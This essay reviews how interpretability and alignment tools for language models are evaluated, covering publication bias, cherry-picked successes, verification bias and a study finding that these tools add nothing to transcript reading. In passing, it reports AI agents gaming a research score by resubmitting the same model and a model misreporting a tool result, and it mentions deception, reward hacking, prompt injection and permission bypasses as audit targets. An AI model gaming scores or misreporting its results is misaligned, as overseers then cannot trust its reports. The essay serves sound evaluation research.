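Showing that a tool failed, rather than that researchers misused it, takes work. When SAEs gave disappointing results for Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the team worried that its SAEs had not been trained on a chat model's own replies. To make the comparison fair, it trained new SAEs on such replies, but these closed only about half the gap. Critics still questioned the choice of task. Sam Marks, who co-wrote the NLA paper, replied that even a perfect SAE might not have done substantially better on it, though he valued the experiments and was grateful for them.

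### A measured case from fluid mechanics

Nobody has counted the unreported failures of alignment tools. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) attempted something close to such a count in a distant part of the field, the use of machine learning to solve the equations that describe moving fluids. Engineers already have standard numerical methods for these equations, and the main hope for machine learning is that it will give a good enough answer faster.

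McGreivy and Hakim searched for every article that met their criteria and compared the speed of machine learning with that of standard methods. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that machine learning was faster and four that it was slower. They then checked whether the 76 comparisons were fair. A standard method can run much faster if less accuracy is required, so a fair comparison must hold either accuracy or running time equal. It must also use an efficient standard method. Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one of these rules, and those with fair comparisons tended to claim smaller gains.

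The reviewers also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method now won seven. In the most cited article, the advantage shrank from up to a thousand times to about seven times.

To look for unreported failures, they took a random sample of articles on solving such equations with machine learning. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned a good or bad experimental result, 220 mentioned only good results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad ones. The repeated comparisons make it hard to believe that this is because machine learning nearly always works.

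McGreivy and Hakim's best evidence comes from a natural experiment. One popular technique, the physics-informed neural network, is known to be much slower than standard methods on this kind of problem. They took 60 random articles that used it and checked how many reported its speed relative to a standard method. Only five did so in the abstract, and seven anywhere in the article. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard method, 61 put the comparison in the abstract. Some of the 60 articles may have focused on something other than speed, which would account for part of the gap. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of biased reporting but not proof.

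The 79% figure is not an estimate for alignment tools, which do a different job for different users, but the motives are more likely to apply. McGreivy and Hakim describe well-meaning researchers who look for ways machine learning could help and are less interested in reporting where it doesn't, in a field where careers depend on the belief that it will be useful. Most people who build alignment tools also want them to work, and for good reasons. The natural experiment also shows that a failure can go unreported inside a published article, so counting unpublished studies would miss some failures.

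The problem is worse for alignment tools because their failures are harder to recognize and to check. When a tool finds nothing in a production model, the team running it may not know whether the tool failed, and outsiders without access to the model's activations cannot repeat the run. By contrast, anyone can time a fluid solver and check its accuracy against a reference solution, so its developers can know when it performs poorly. Outsiders can also repeat the comparison, as McGreivy and Hakim did ten times.

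### Negative results that did appear

Laboratories do publish unwelcome results about these tools, sometimes against their own interests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had invested heavily in SAEs before reporting that a simpler method was better at detecting harmful requests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, published at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found no consistent advantage for SAEs over ordinary methods across 113 datasets. The study of activation oracles appeared at ICML a year later, as did *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), which includes preliminary negative results alongside an improved way of training the oracles. The NLA paper reports that NLAs did not significantly raise the number of odd behaviours that agents found in the auditing game.

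These examples show that the field does not simply suppress negative results, and they suggest what such a result needs to get published. The SAE studies used tasks with labelled answers and compared the tool with a standard alternative, so a poor score was informative. Those studies and the oracle study used models that anyone can download, such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, so critics could rerun the tests. So many people were working on SAEs that negative results about them were worth a paper. A similar result for a little-known tool would have interested far fewer readers.

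An informal outlet also helped. Google DeepMind's team didn't consider its SAE results a good fit for a paper and posted them as a list of short notes. In an earlier set of such notes, modelled on Anthropic's monthly updates, Google DeepMind had asked readers to treat the contents as ideas "shared by a colleague at a lab meeting" and not as work on which the team would stake its reputation. Such notes make it easier to admit a failure, although they are also easier to overlook than a paper. The SAE post still found readers, and the forum where it appeared featured it, partly for reporting negative results and partly because the team explained how those results had changed its research plans.

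Individual researchers also mattered. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind co-authored both SAE studies and helped supervise the work on oracles. A senior researcher's support for such work is encouraging, but if so many of the published negative results depend on one person's circle, other groups have probably left many of theirs unpublished. Kantamneni later became a lead author of the NLA paper at Anthropic, so in that case a prominent negative result did not end a career in interpretability.

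*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs misled the researchers at first, and that the improvements disappeared each time they worked hard on a strong baseline. The researchers found this discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win". If they had stopped earlier, they could have published a positive paper in good faith.

Kantamneni and colleagues also noted in 2025 that there were few negative results about SAEs. They knew of only two studies in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task, but they listed only three in which SAEs had helped, each built around a single example. The field had run few practical tests of any kind by then, so people hiding negative results only partly explains why there were so few.

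Almost all of these published failures concern a method's average performance on a task with known answers. The blackmail test is a rare exception from a production model, and it depended on the model having written down its suspicion. If an auditor uses an NLA to read thirty strange transcripts from a new model and learns nothing from any of them, the auditor has no labels to score the tool against, and others can't repeat the attempt because the model isn't public. The auditor also has a release date to meet, and will most likely move on to the next transcript without reporting the failed attempts.

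## How much one success proves when the number of tries is unknown

When a team doesn't report its failed attempts, readers can't tell how many tries a success took. A simple probability calculation shows how much that number matters.

### Successes by chance

Suppose a tool is useless because its readings have nothing to do with what the model is computing. People are good at finding meaning in text, so 5% of transcripts still yield a reading that persuades the team. The team runs the tool on 60 transcripts. (Both numbers are invented.) On average, it will get 60 × 0.05 = 3 persuasive readings. The chance that one transcript yields no persuasive reading is 0.95, so the chance that all 60 yield none is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The team therefore has about a 95% chance of getting at least one persuasive reading to publish.

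*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (Komiyama and Maehara, 2018) gives the chance of at least one false success in *N* independent tries as 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ, where α is the chance of a false success on each try. At 5% per try, 14 tries are enough to make at least one false success more likely than not.

Komiyama and Maehara's paper is about researchers who promote a new machine learning algorithm and choose which datasets to report. Asking these researchers for more examples doesn't solve the problem, because if the pool of datasets is large, someone who has to report almost half of it can still make a worthless algorithm look significantly better than its rival. In one experiment, Komiyama and Maehara compared two standard algorithms on 66 datasets. One algorithm won on most of them, but they could make the other look superior by choosing which datasets to include.

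Useless readings can be persuasive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. According to the paper, several interpretability methods, including SAEs, can likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks that have learned nothing because their internal settings are random.

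The paper doesn't report how often this happens with a production model, and the rate for any given tool could be well above or below 5%. A team could estimate that rate by showing colleagues readings from other transcripts and counting how often they still see a convincing explanation.

### How far one success should move a reader

A useful tool, by comparison, might succeed on 25% of cases. This number is also invented, but it is close to the one prompt in four that Lindsey and colleagues reported for attribution graphs. By Bayes' rule, a reader should multiply their prior odds that the tool is useful by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the tool is useful divided by its probability if the tool is useless.

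If the team names one case in advance and the tool succeeds on it, the likelihood ratio is 0.25 / 0.05 = 5. A reader who thought the tool equally likely to be useful or useless should now put the chance that it is useful at 5/6, or 83%.

If the reader learns only that the tool succeeded at least once in 60 tries, the likelihood ratio is much closer to 1. A useful tool is almost certain to succeed at least once, since 1 − 0.75⁶⁰ is very nearly 1, but a useless tool also does so 95% of the time. The ratio is therefore 1 / 0.954, or about 1.05, and the same reader should move from 50% to only 51%.

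| Number of tries | Chance of at least one success, useful tool | Chance of at least one success, useless tool | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 76% | 23% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 94% | 40% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 99.7% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 60 | nearly 100% | 95% | 1.05 |

Usually the reader doesn't know which row applies. Suppose they consider one try and 60 tries equally likely, and the team publishes whenever it has a success. The chance of seeing a published success is then (0.25 + 1) / 2 = 0.625 if the tool is useful and (0.05 + 0.954) / 2 = 0.502 if it is useless. The ratio is about 1.25, much closer to the 1.05 for 60 tries than to the 5 for one try, because a team that made 60 tries is far more likely to have a success to publish.

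Several success stories are better evidence than one, but weaker evidence than they seem. Four successes on four cases named in advance would favour the tool being useful rather than useless by 5⁴ = 625 to 1. At least four successes in 60 tries would favour it by only 2.8 to 1, since a useless tool gets that many about 35% of the time.

A complete count would be far more informative than any of these stories. Fifteen successes in 60 tries would favour "useful" by more than 700,000 to 1, while three would favour "useless" by more than 5,000 to 1. These odds are too extreme to take literally, because they assume that the two success rates are exactly right and that the tries are independent. Transcripts of the same odd behaviour are not independent, so 60 of them may provide only as much evidence as a few separate tries. But a team with either count could publish the same three stories, and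 readers who saw only the stories could not tell which count the team had.

Naming the transcript in advance also doesn't guarantee a single try. If the team can still choose the layer, the tokens and what counts as a success, a useless tool has many chances to appear to work on that one transcript.

A sufficiently specific success can be strong evidence that a tool is useful even if it took many tries. Suppose a useful tool produces some specific, independently confirmed finding on 5% of cases and a useless tool does so on 0.1% (these rates are also invented). One success on a case named in advance favours "useful" by 50 to 1, and at least one success in 60 tries still favours it by about 16 to 1. The faulty training data behind Claude's language switching might be such a finding. A tool that produced random text would rarely have pointed to Russian before any Russian appeared, and even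 more rarely to a fault that somebody then found in the data. However, this argument works only if the team got the idea from the tool and could not have got it as easily from the transcripts.

### When a team checks only the striking readings

So far a success has meant a story that persuades the team. Teams also check some of their readings against other evidence, and which ones they check affects what the results mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team investigates 200 puzzling behaviours with its tool and gets 40 striking readings. It checks 12 of these, confirms nine and publishes four.

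| What is measured | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Published readings that were right | 4 / 4 | 100% |
| Checked readings that were right | 9 / 12 | 75% |
| Investigations that led to a confirmed reading | 9 / 200 | 4.5% |
| The same share if all 28 unchecked striking readings were true | (9 + 28) / 200 | 18.5% |

Readers see only the first row. If the team picked the 12 readings at random, 75% is a fair estimate for all 40 striking readings, which would mean about 30 are true, or 15% of investigations. More likely, the team checked the readings that looked most promising or were easiest to check, in which case a smaller share of the other 28 may be true.

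None of these figures measures how often the tool misses a real problem. To calculate that, the team would have to know how many of the other 160 investigations involved a problem that the tool failed to reveal, and the team checked none of them.

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. Doctors often confirm a diagnosis with an invasive procedure, such as a biopsy, mostly on patients whose first test was positive. A study limited to patients with a confirmed diagnosis will therefore include few whom the test missed, so the test will seem to catch more disease than it does. Ransohoff and Feinstein described this as work-up bias in 1978. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, traces the term "verification bias" to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes, who also worked out a correction.

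Begg and Greenes estimate the test's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, as *A* / (*A* + *B*). *A* is the number of patients who tested positive multiplied by the share of checked positives who were sick, and *B* is the same product for patients who tested negative. Alonzo applies this to a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain, whom doctors tested for coronary artery disease with ultrasound. They checked 50 of the 80 positive patients and found disease in 43, but checked only 28 of the 407 negative patients and found disease in 15. Among the checked patients alone, the test detected 43 of 58 cases, or 74%. With the correction, *A* is 43/50 × 80 ≈ 69 and *B* is 15/28 × 407 ≈ 218, so the estimated sensitivity falls to 24%.

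In the invented tool example, *A* is 9/12 × 40 = 30, but *B* is 160 × 0/0, which is undefined. The extremes can still be calculated, using a method that Alonzo credits to Kosinski and Barnhart. If all the unchecked striking readings were false and there was a real problem in all 160 other investigations, the tool caught 9 of 169 problems, or 5%. If there was no problem in any of the 160, it caught 100%. The data are consistent with any figure between these two.

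Checking a few of the 160 would help, but perhaps not much. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) show that the correction is unstable when it depends on a few missed cases. In their hypothetical screening programme, doctors biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with a normal scan. The corrected sensitivity is 77% if they find two cancers and 87% if they find one. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The researchers had found no missed cases among the women they checked, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

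The correction also assumes that only the test result affected which patients the doctors checked. An auditor who follows up an unremarkable reading because the transcript looked suspicious would violate this assumption.

For some medical tests, nobody can check a negative result. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of scans for the spread of oesophageal cancer. A surgeon can take a sample from a bright spot on the scan, but without one, the surgeon doesn't know "where to biopsy". An auditor whose tool produces nothing striking is in much the same position.

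### The best of many

The number of tries also matters when a team tests many methods and reports the one with the highest score. A method's score depends partly on its merit and partly on luck, such as an easy sample of test questions or a favourable random seed. The top score probably belongs to a method that was both good and lucky, so on average it overstates that method's merit.

In the extreme case, every method is equally good. If 150 such methods have scores that vary by luck with a standard deviation of 5 points (an invented figure), the highest scorer will on average appear about 13 points better than it is. A fresh test corrects this because the winner's quality is unchanged and its new luck is as likely to be bad as good. Komiyama and Maehara suggest a similar remedy for picked datasets, in which an inspector tests the algorithm on additional datasets drawn without bias. Unlike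 a statistical correction, this doesn't require an estimate of how many datasets the researcher chose from, which they say is generally hard to infer.

This effect is unusually easy to see in automated research, because the system records every try. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had teams of AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth), in small open models. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. The score combined three to five benchmarks and measured the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method had closed.

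The agents proposed 1,601 methods, by the paper's count. For each behaviour, the paper shows the scores of all the methods, which number between 44 and 221. The winning scores range from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

Chen and colleagues then tested the winners in two ways. They had kept one benchmark per behaviour hidden from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. They then picked the leading method with the best hidden-benchmark score and put it through Petri, an audit in which an AI model invents scenarios to provoke the behaviour. Because they had used the hidden benchmark to select the method, they treat only Petri as the final test. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison. This is good evidence that the methods work, and much better evidence than the winning scores alone.

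The winners' success is weaker evidence that they were better than the other methods. For two behaviours, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the ranking. On deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1, in the same order. The search found methods that helped, but the differences in the upper half of the ranking mostly did not appear in the audit. Luck in the original scores would produce this pattern, but Chen and colleagues consider it an open question because only four methods were tested per behaviour.

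Some agents deliberately exploited luck. The team confirmed 39 attempts at cheating, and in 26 of them an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these resubmissions reached the top three.

A winner can also disappoint for reasons other than luck. In a separate experiment, a team of agents worked against a single prompt injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on one unseen benchmark and −11.9% on another, meaning that the model got worse. Luck could hardly explain a drop that large. The method had fitted something peculiar to the first benchmark, and new questions from that benchmark would probably not have exposed the problem, so a fresh test has to differ from the original in the ways that matter for the claim.

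The paper also compares the agents with 28 human researchers, who contributed at most seven ideas for any one behaviour and could not revise them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores and is therefore "biased upwards". Luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) the agents' best method closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%.

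Selection matters more in the experiment closest to a production model. An agent tried over 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the best set closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was an independent test in the main study, but here the agent was optimising its score on a Petri audit. The 65% is also the best result from over 50 tries, so it is probably somewhat too high.

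### From a small model to production

An earlier study gives an idea of how much can be lost between a winning score and practical use. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents try to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, while the agents reached 0.97 in five.

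The agents could submit unlimited answers for scoring, which Wen and colleagues say in effect turned the test set into a validation set, used for choosing among methods. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. The team therefore tried the two leading methods on other kinds of task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse.

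The study reports a failed attempt to transfer a method to production training. On Claude Sonnet 4, the best of several configurations gained half a point on a test of helpfulness, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not properly extract the necessary signal from the larger model, and they tried only one idea, so the failure is weak evidence about the other methods.

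The accounts also differ on which method was tested in production. Anthropic calls it the agents' "most effective method". Wen and colleagues identify it as one of the best methods, with a score of 0.78, but not the one that scored 0.97. Readers of the announcement would conclude that the top-scoring method had failed in production, but the paper reports no production test of that method.

### When one case is enough

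The number of tries hardly matters for a claim that something is possible, such as that a language model can plan a rhyme ahead. If models never did this, no number of tries would produce a genuine case.

This holds only if the case is genuine. If the check used to confirm successes gives a false confirmation once in a thousand tries (another invented figure), 60 tries have about a 6% chance of producing at least one, and 3,000 tries have a 95% chance. The check therefore has to be more reliable when the case comes from a larger number of tries.

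A developer can also act on a single finding without knowing the tool's success rate. Once Anthropic had found training data that paired English prompts with foreign-language replies, it had good reason to correct the data, whether the tool had helped with half the puzzles or one in two hundred. It would need to know the rate to decide how much of the next audit to do with the tool.

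## Testing whether the tool added anything

A tool could succeed on every case and still add nothing, if someone could have reached the same conclusions by reading the transcripts alone. Developers seldom compare the tool against that baseline. More often, they check its interpretation against evidence from other methods.

### What corroboration can show

In the rigged calculator case, the calculator returned 492, but Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. The instructions also described the calculator's output as hidden from the user. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had gone back to an answer it had worked out in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active throughout the original problem, before the calculator ran. A feature for numbers ending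 in 92 was active on the calculator's output but contributed less to the reply.

The graph supports the reading because it comes from a different method, and both methods would have to go wrong in the same direction to agree on a wrong reading. But a graph only estimates how much each feature contributed. A stronger check is to change the feature and see whether the output changes as predicted. Šekrst and Geld use an earlier experiment of this kind as their benchmark. In it, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers swapped in a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no such experiment for the calculator, such as suppressing the feature for 91 to see whether the model would report 492.

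A changed prompt could also test the reading. If the model ignored the calculator because it already had an answer, it should rely on the calculator for sums it can't do without one. As with the champagne swap, though, such edits are better evidence about behaviour than about belief. For instance, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary use. The NLA's descriptions then suggested suspicion of a test less often in some evaluations and more often in none, though several of the differences were within the noise. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they point out that a state encoding artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to the rewriting just as a belief about being tested would.

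Steering means adding a chosen direction to an activation and seeing what the model then writes. For the couplet about the carrot, the direction was the difference, Δ, between the activations rebuilt from the "mouse" and "rabbit" descriptions. The team replaced the original activation *h* with *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖, where α sets the steering strength. When α was 0.5 or higher, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. Even so, the team describes the steering as successful only about 50% of the time.

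That 50% doesn't measure the share of NLA readings that are true, because the steering may have failed for other reasons. The plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may have rebuilt it imperfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the successes could also have another explanation, since a push towards "mouse" might make the model more likely to write that word whether or not it had planned a rhyme. Their edit from "reward" to "penalty" avoids this problem because the edit mentioned no numbers, yet the model then gave more odd ones. A push in a random direction had less effect.

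Training data can corroborate a reading from outside the model, as it did for the language switching, but it can also corroborate a suspicion that came before the reading. Opus 4.6 sometimes repeated a wrong answer, such as 48, while its own working kept giving 24. The team called this behaviour answer thrashing. They already suspected that the model had memorised problems with incorrect answers before they used an NLA to investigate.

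These checks help establish whether a reading is true, but not whether the investigators needed the tool. In the calculator case, they could have found the early answer from the attribution graph alone, or perhaps from a colleague who knew that the model can do simple sums. Šekrst and Geld call the advice to treat NLA readings as hypotheses and verify them independently "sound exactly where it is least needed", because investigators can already check explanations of ordinary behaviour in other ways. For a hidden objective in a production model, there may be no independent check.

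### Predicting the effect of an edit

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues compared three tools directly with reading the transcript. They built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and runs experiments to identify what triggers it. They then tested whether the tools helped an AI agent predict the results of those experiments.

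CHIVE starts from 4,714 prompts, about nine in ten from real conversations between users and chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each from the model under study. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them, and writes a yes-or-no question to check whether a given response shows the behaviour. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways and collects 30 new responses to each version, and another model counts how many show the behaviour. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the team keeps investigations that score at least 8 out of 10. Each investigation costs about two dollars.

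One prompt to Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, was a request to explain an animation script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the rounded number is between 0 and 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma's output gave the range as 2 to 9, and the range was wrong in 26 of 30 responses.

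The team turns each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The team leaves out everything in between, because with 30 responses chance alone can move the rate noticeably. Applied to the function, these thresholds work as follows:

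| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error | Change in points | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 of 30 | | |
| Rename the parameters `a` and `b` | 1 of 30 | −83 | True |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 13 of 30 | −43 | Left out |
| Rename the parameters `upper` and `lower` | 17 of 30 | −30 | Left out |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 22 of 30 | −13 | False |
| Remove the surrounding code | 28 of 30 | +7 | False |

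Gemma traced the arithmetic correctly step by step, but its summary was wrong because it was based on the names "max" and "min", which suggest the two ends of a range. The false claims in this test are also plausible, because each was a hypothesis that the investigating agent had chosen to test.

Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims. The team removed claims that had a vague mechanism, relied on edits that changed several things at once, or rested on results that a second run did not reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model from Alibaba.

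A predictor receives a transcript and a claim and gives the probability that the claim is true. In the main experiments, the predictor is Claude Opus 4.8. The baseline predictor gets only the transcript and the claim, while each of the others can also call one tool up to five times. With an activation oracle, the predictor picks a stretch of the transcript and asks any question about it. With an NLA, it picks up to 32 tokens per call and gets a description of each activation. With an SAE, it gets the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because all three had helped in auditing games.

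The score is the AUROC, which is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. These are the results for the claims about Gemma:

| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
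| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA or the SAE than without them. The result was the same for the claims about Qwen3-8B.

Karvonen and colleagues then tried to improve the tools' results by varying the number of calls and the tokens per call. The difference from the baseline stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. They don't report the endpoints of these intervals, but by a rough calculation, the 95% margin on a single AUROC of 0.81 with 1,294 claims is about ±0.02. Comparing predictors on the same claims narrows it. The experiment could therefore have missed an uplift of 0.01, but probably not one of 0.05.

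They also revised the prompts by hand and left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to optimise the prompts and settings for each tool. For short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token at once. They repeated the test on all 4,433 Gemma claims without the quality filters, and on Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched on. None of these changes produced any uplift.

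### Why the tools did not help

The predictors used what the tools gave them. In one case, a user pasted in code recovered from a finished program, and Gemma wrongly explained an odd expression in it as a trick to stop the compiler optimising. The predictors then estimated how likely Gemma was to make the same mistake if it saw the expression alone. The transcript reader thought the surrounding code had caused the mistake and put the probability at 25%. The NLA's descriptions kept repeating the phrase about preventing optimisation and never mentioned recovered code, which suggested a memorised association. The predictor with the NLA correctly raised its estimate to 72%.

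Other readings misled the predictor. Gemma once looked up a channel called "xqc" on the streaming site Twitch, although the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma had copied the name from elsewhere in the prompt, where it was the default setting of a different function. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Its estimate moved in the wrong direction, from 56% to 32%.

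Tool output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For 479 claims in which the edit changed Gemma's behaviour, Opus 4.8 checked whether any NLA description the predictor had requested stated that the edited part caused the behaviour. It found such a statement for three claims, or 0.6%. Checking every token of the transcripts raised the figure only to 1.2%, so poor choice of tokens wasn't the reason. For the `randomNum` mistake, Karvonen and colleagues report that the NLA described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max". This helped the predictor suspect the parameter names, but both the names and the wrong range were already in the transcript.

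Weaker hints appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, so they carried some information. But adding them to the transcript reader's predictions improved the AUROC by only 0.001, which means the transcript already contained nearly all of that information. The NLA also made predictors more likely to think that an edit would have no effect. Their accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Perhaps they took the lack of a stated cause as a sign that there was none, which would be a mistake because the NLA's output almost never states causes.

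### Suggesting hypotheses and choosing between them

Predicting the effect of an edit tests whether a tool can distinguish right hypotheses from wrong ones. Defenders of NLAs can reply that they are meant for an earlier stage, generating hypotheses for other methods to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs for this use, and their paper contains some of the few public examples of it.

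Karvonen and colleagues therefore ran a second test on four of those examples. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked a model ten times for its five best hypotheses. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, which were trained before the NLA paper came out. Opus 4.8 judged which guess, if any, matched the published cause.

| Behaviour | Published cause | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: first three |
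|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching | Translated prompts paired with untranslated replies in training | 9/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Misreported tool result | The model trusted an answer it had already computed | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Rhyming couplet | The model chose the rhyme before writing the line | 2/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| Answer thrashing | The model had memorised a wrong answer | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |

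For every behaviour and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of the samples. This is the most direct evidence so far that the tool may not have been needed in a well-known success story.

The test is not conclusive, because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. Someone who knows that the training data was at fault will tend to mention the details that point there, even when trying to be fair. A better test would use the original report of the behaviour, written before anyone had explained it. For the couplet, Opus 4.5's training data may also have included the finding about planned rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues published it in March 2025, and the model was released that November.

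On the other hand, fewer than four of the hypotheses are fully attributable to the NLA. The planned rhyme came from the earlier work with attribution graphs, and the team had its theory of answer thrashing before it used the NLA. The other two are the language switching and the calculator, and both models correctly guessed the cause of the calculator case on the first attempt every time.

Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model can nearly always produce a roughly correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, the harder task is to find the right one on the list. A tool that moved the right hypothesis from fiftieth place to first would still be valuable when each check is slow. Editing a prompt is quick, but searching a company's training data for an unknown fault could take weeks. A trial could measure this benefit by counting how many hypotheses investigators check, with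 and without the tool, before they reach the right one. For the language switching, the table suggests that the tool would save only a few checks, since even Opus 4.5 usually had the answer among its first three guesses.

Some direct evidence also suggests that NLA descriptions are poor at separating similar hypotheses. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used an NLA's own reconstructor to turn competing descriptions into activations, then compared how close each came to the original activation. The NLA's description came closer than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against a fluent alternative with one claim made false, it came closer in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The standard error was 6.7 points, so that result is compatible with chance. The experiment covered one NLA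 and only claims about the input text, which ought to be the easiest kind.

Hypothesis generation has other uses that neither of Karvonen and colleagues' tests covers. For example, an auditor with no particular behaviour to explain can run a tool over thousands of transcripts and look for unusual descriptions. The tool's value in this case depends on how many real problems it helps find that a similar search of the transcripts alone would miss.

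### How far the null result reaches

Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why their tools might do better in a real audit. Most behaviours in their test are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. System cards cover more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which the model may represent more distinctly. They add that a lack of uplift on simple, checkable behaviour is not encouraging for behaviour that is harder to check.

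Investigators in an audit can also concentrate on tool outputs that are unusually specific or surprising, while the test measured average performance. If one output in fifty is decisive and the rest are useless, a tool could show almost no average uplift and still be worth having. Investigators would have to recognise the decisive output, though, and the xqc case shows that a specific output can be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could test separately whether the most specific outputs give any uplift.

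The test also excludes interventions, because a predictor who could edit the prompt would run the experiment it was supposed to predict, and steering the model's activations would come close to that. Auditors can intervene, and much of the best evidence in the published cases came from interventions. The null result therefore applies to tools that only read activations. It doesn't cover methods that trace how one feature affects another, such as attribution graphs, and Karvonen and colleagues think explaining causes may require that kind of access.

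The remaining objection is that the test contained no claims about what a model believed, though system cards often make them, for instance that the model regarded a way around its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues reply that such a statement reassures readers only because it implies a causal claim, that the model would have held back if it had thought the bypass illegitimate. They still consider the tools valuable, because no other method provides evidence about internal states. Until the tools show uplift, however, they think causal claims based on tool output "should only be treated as suggestive evidence".

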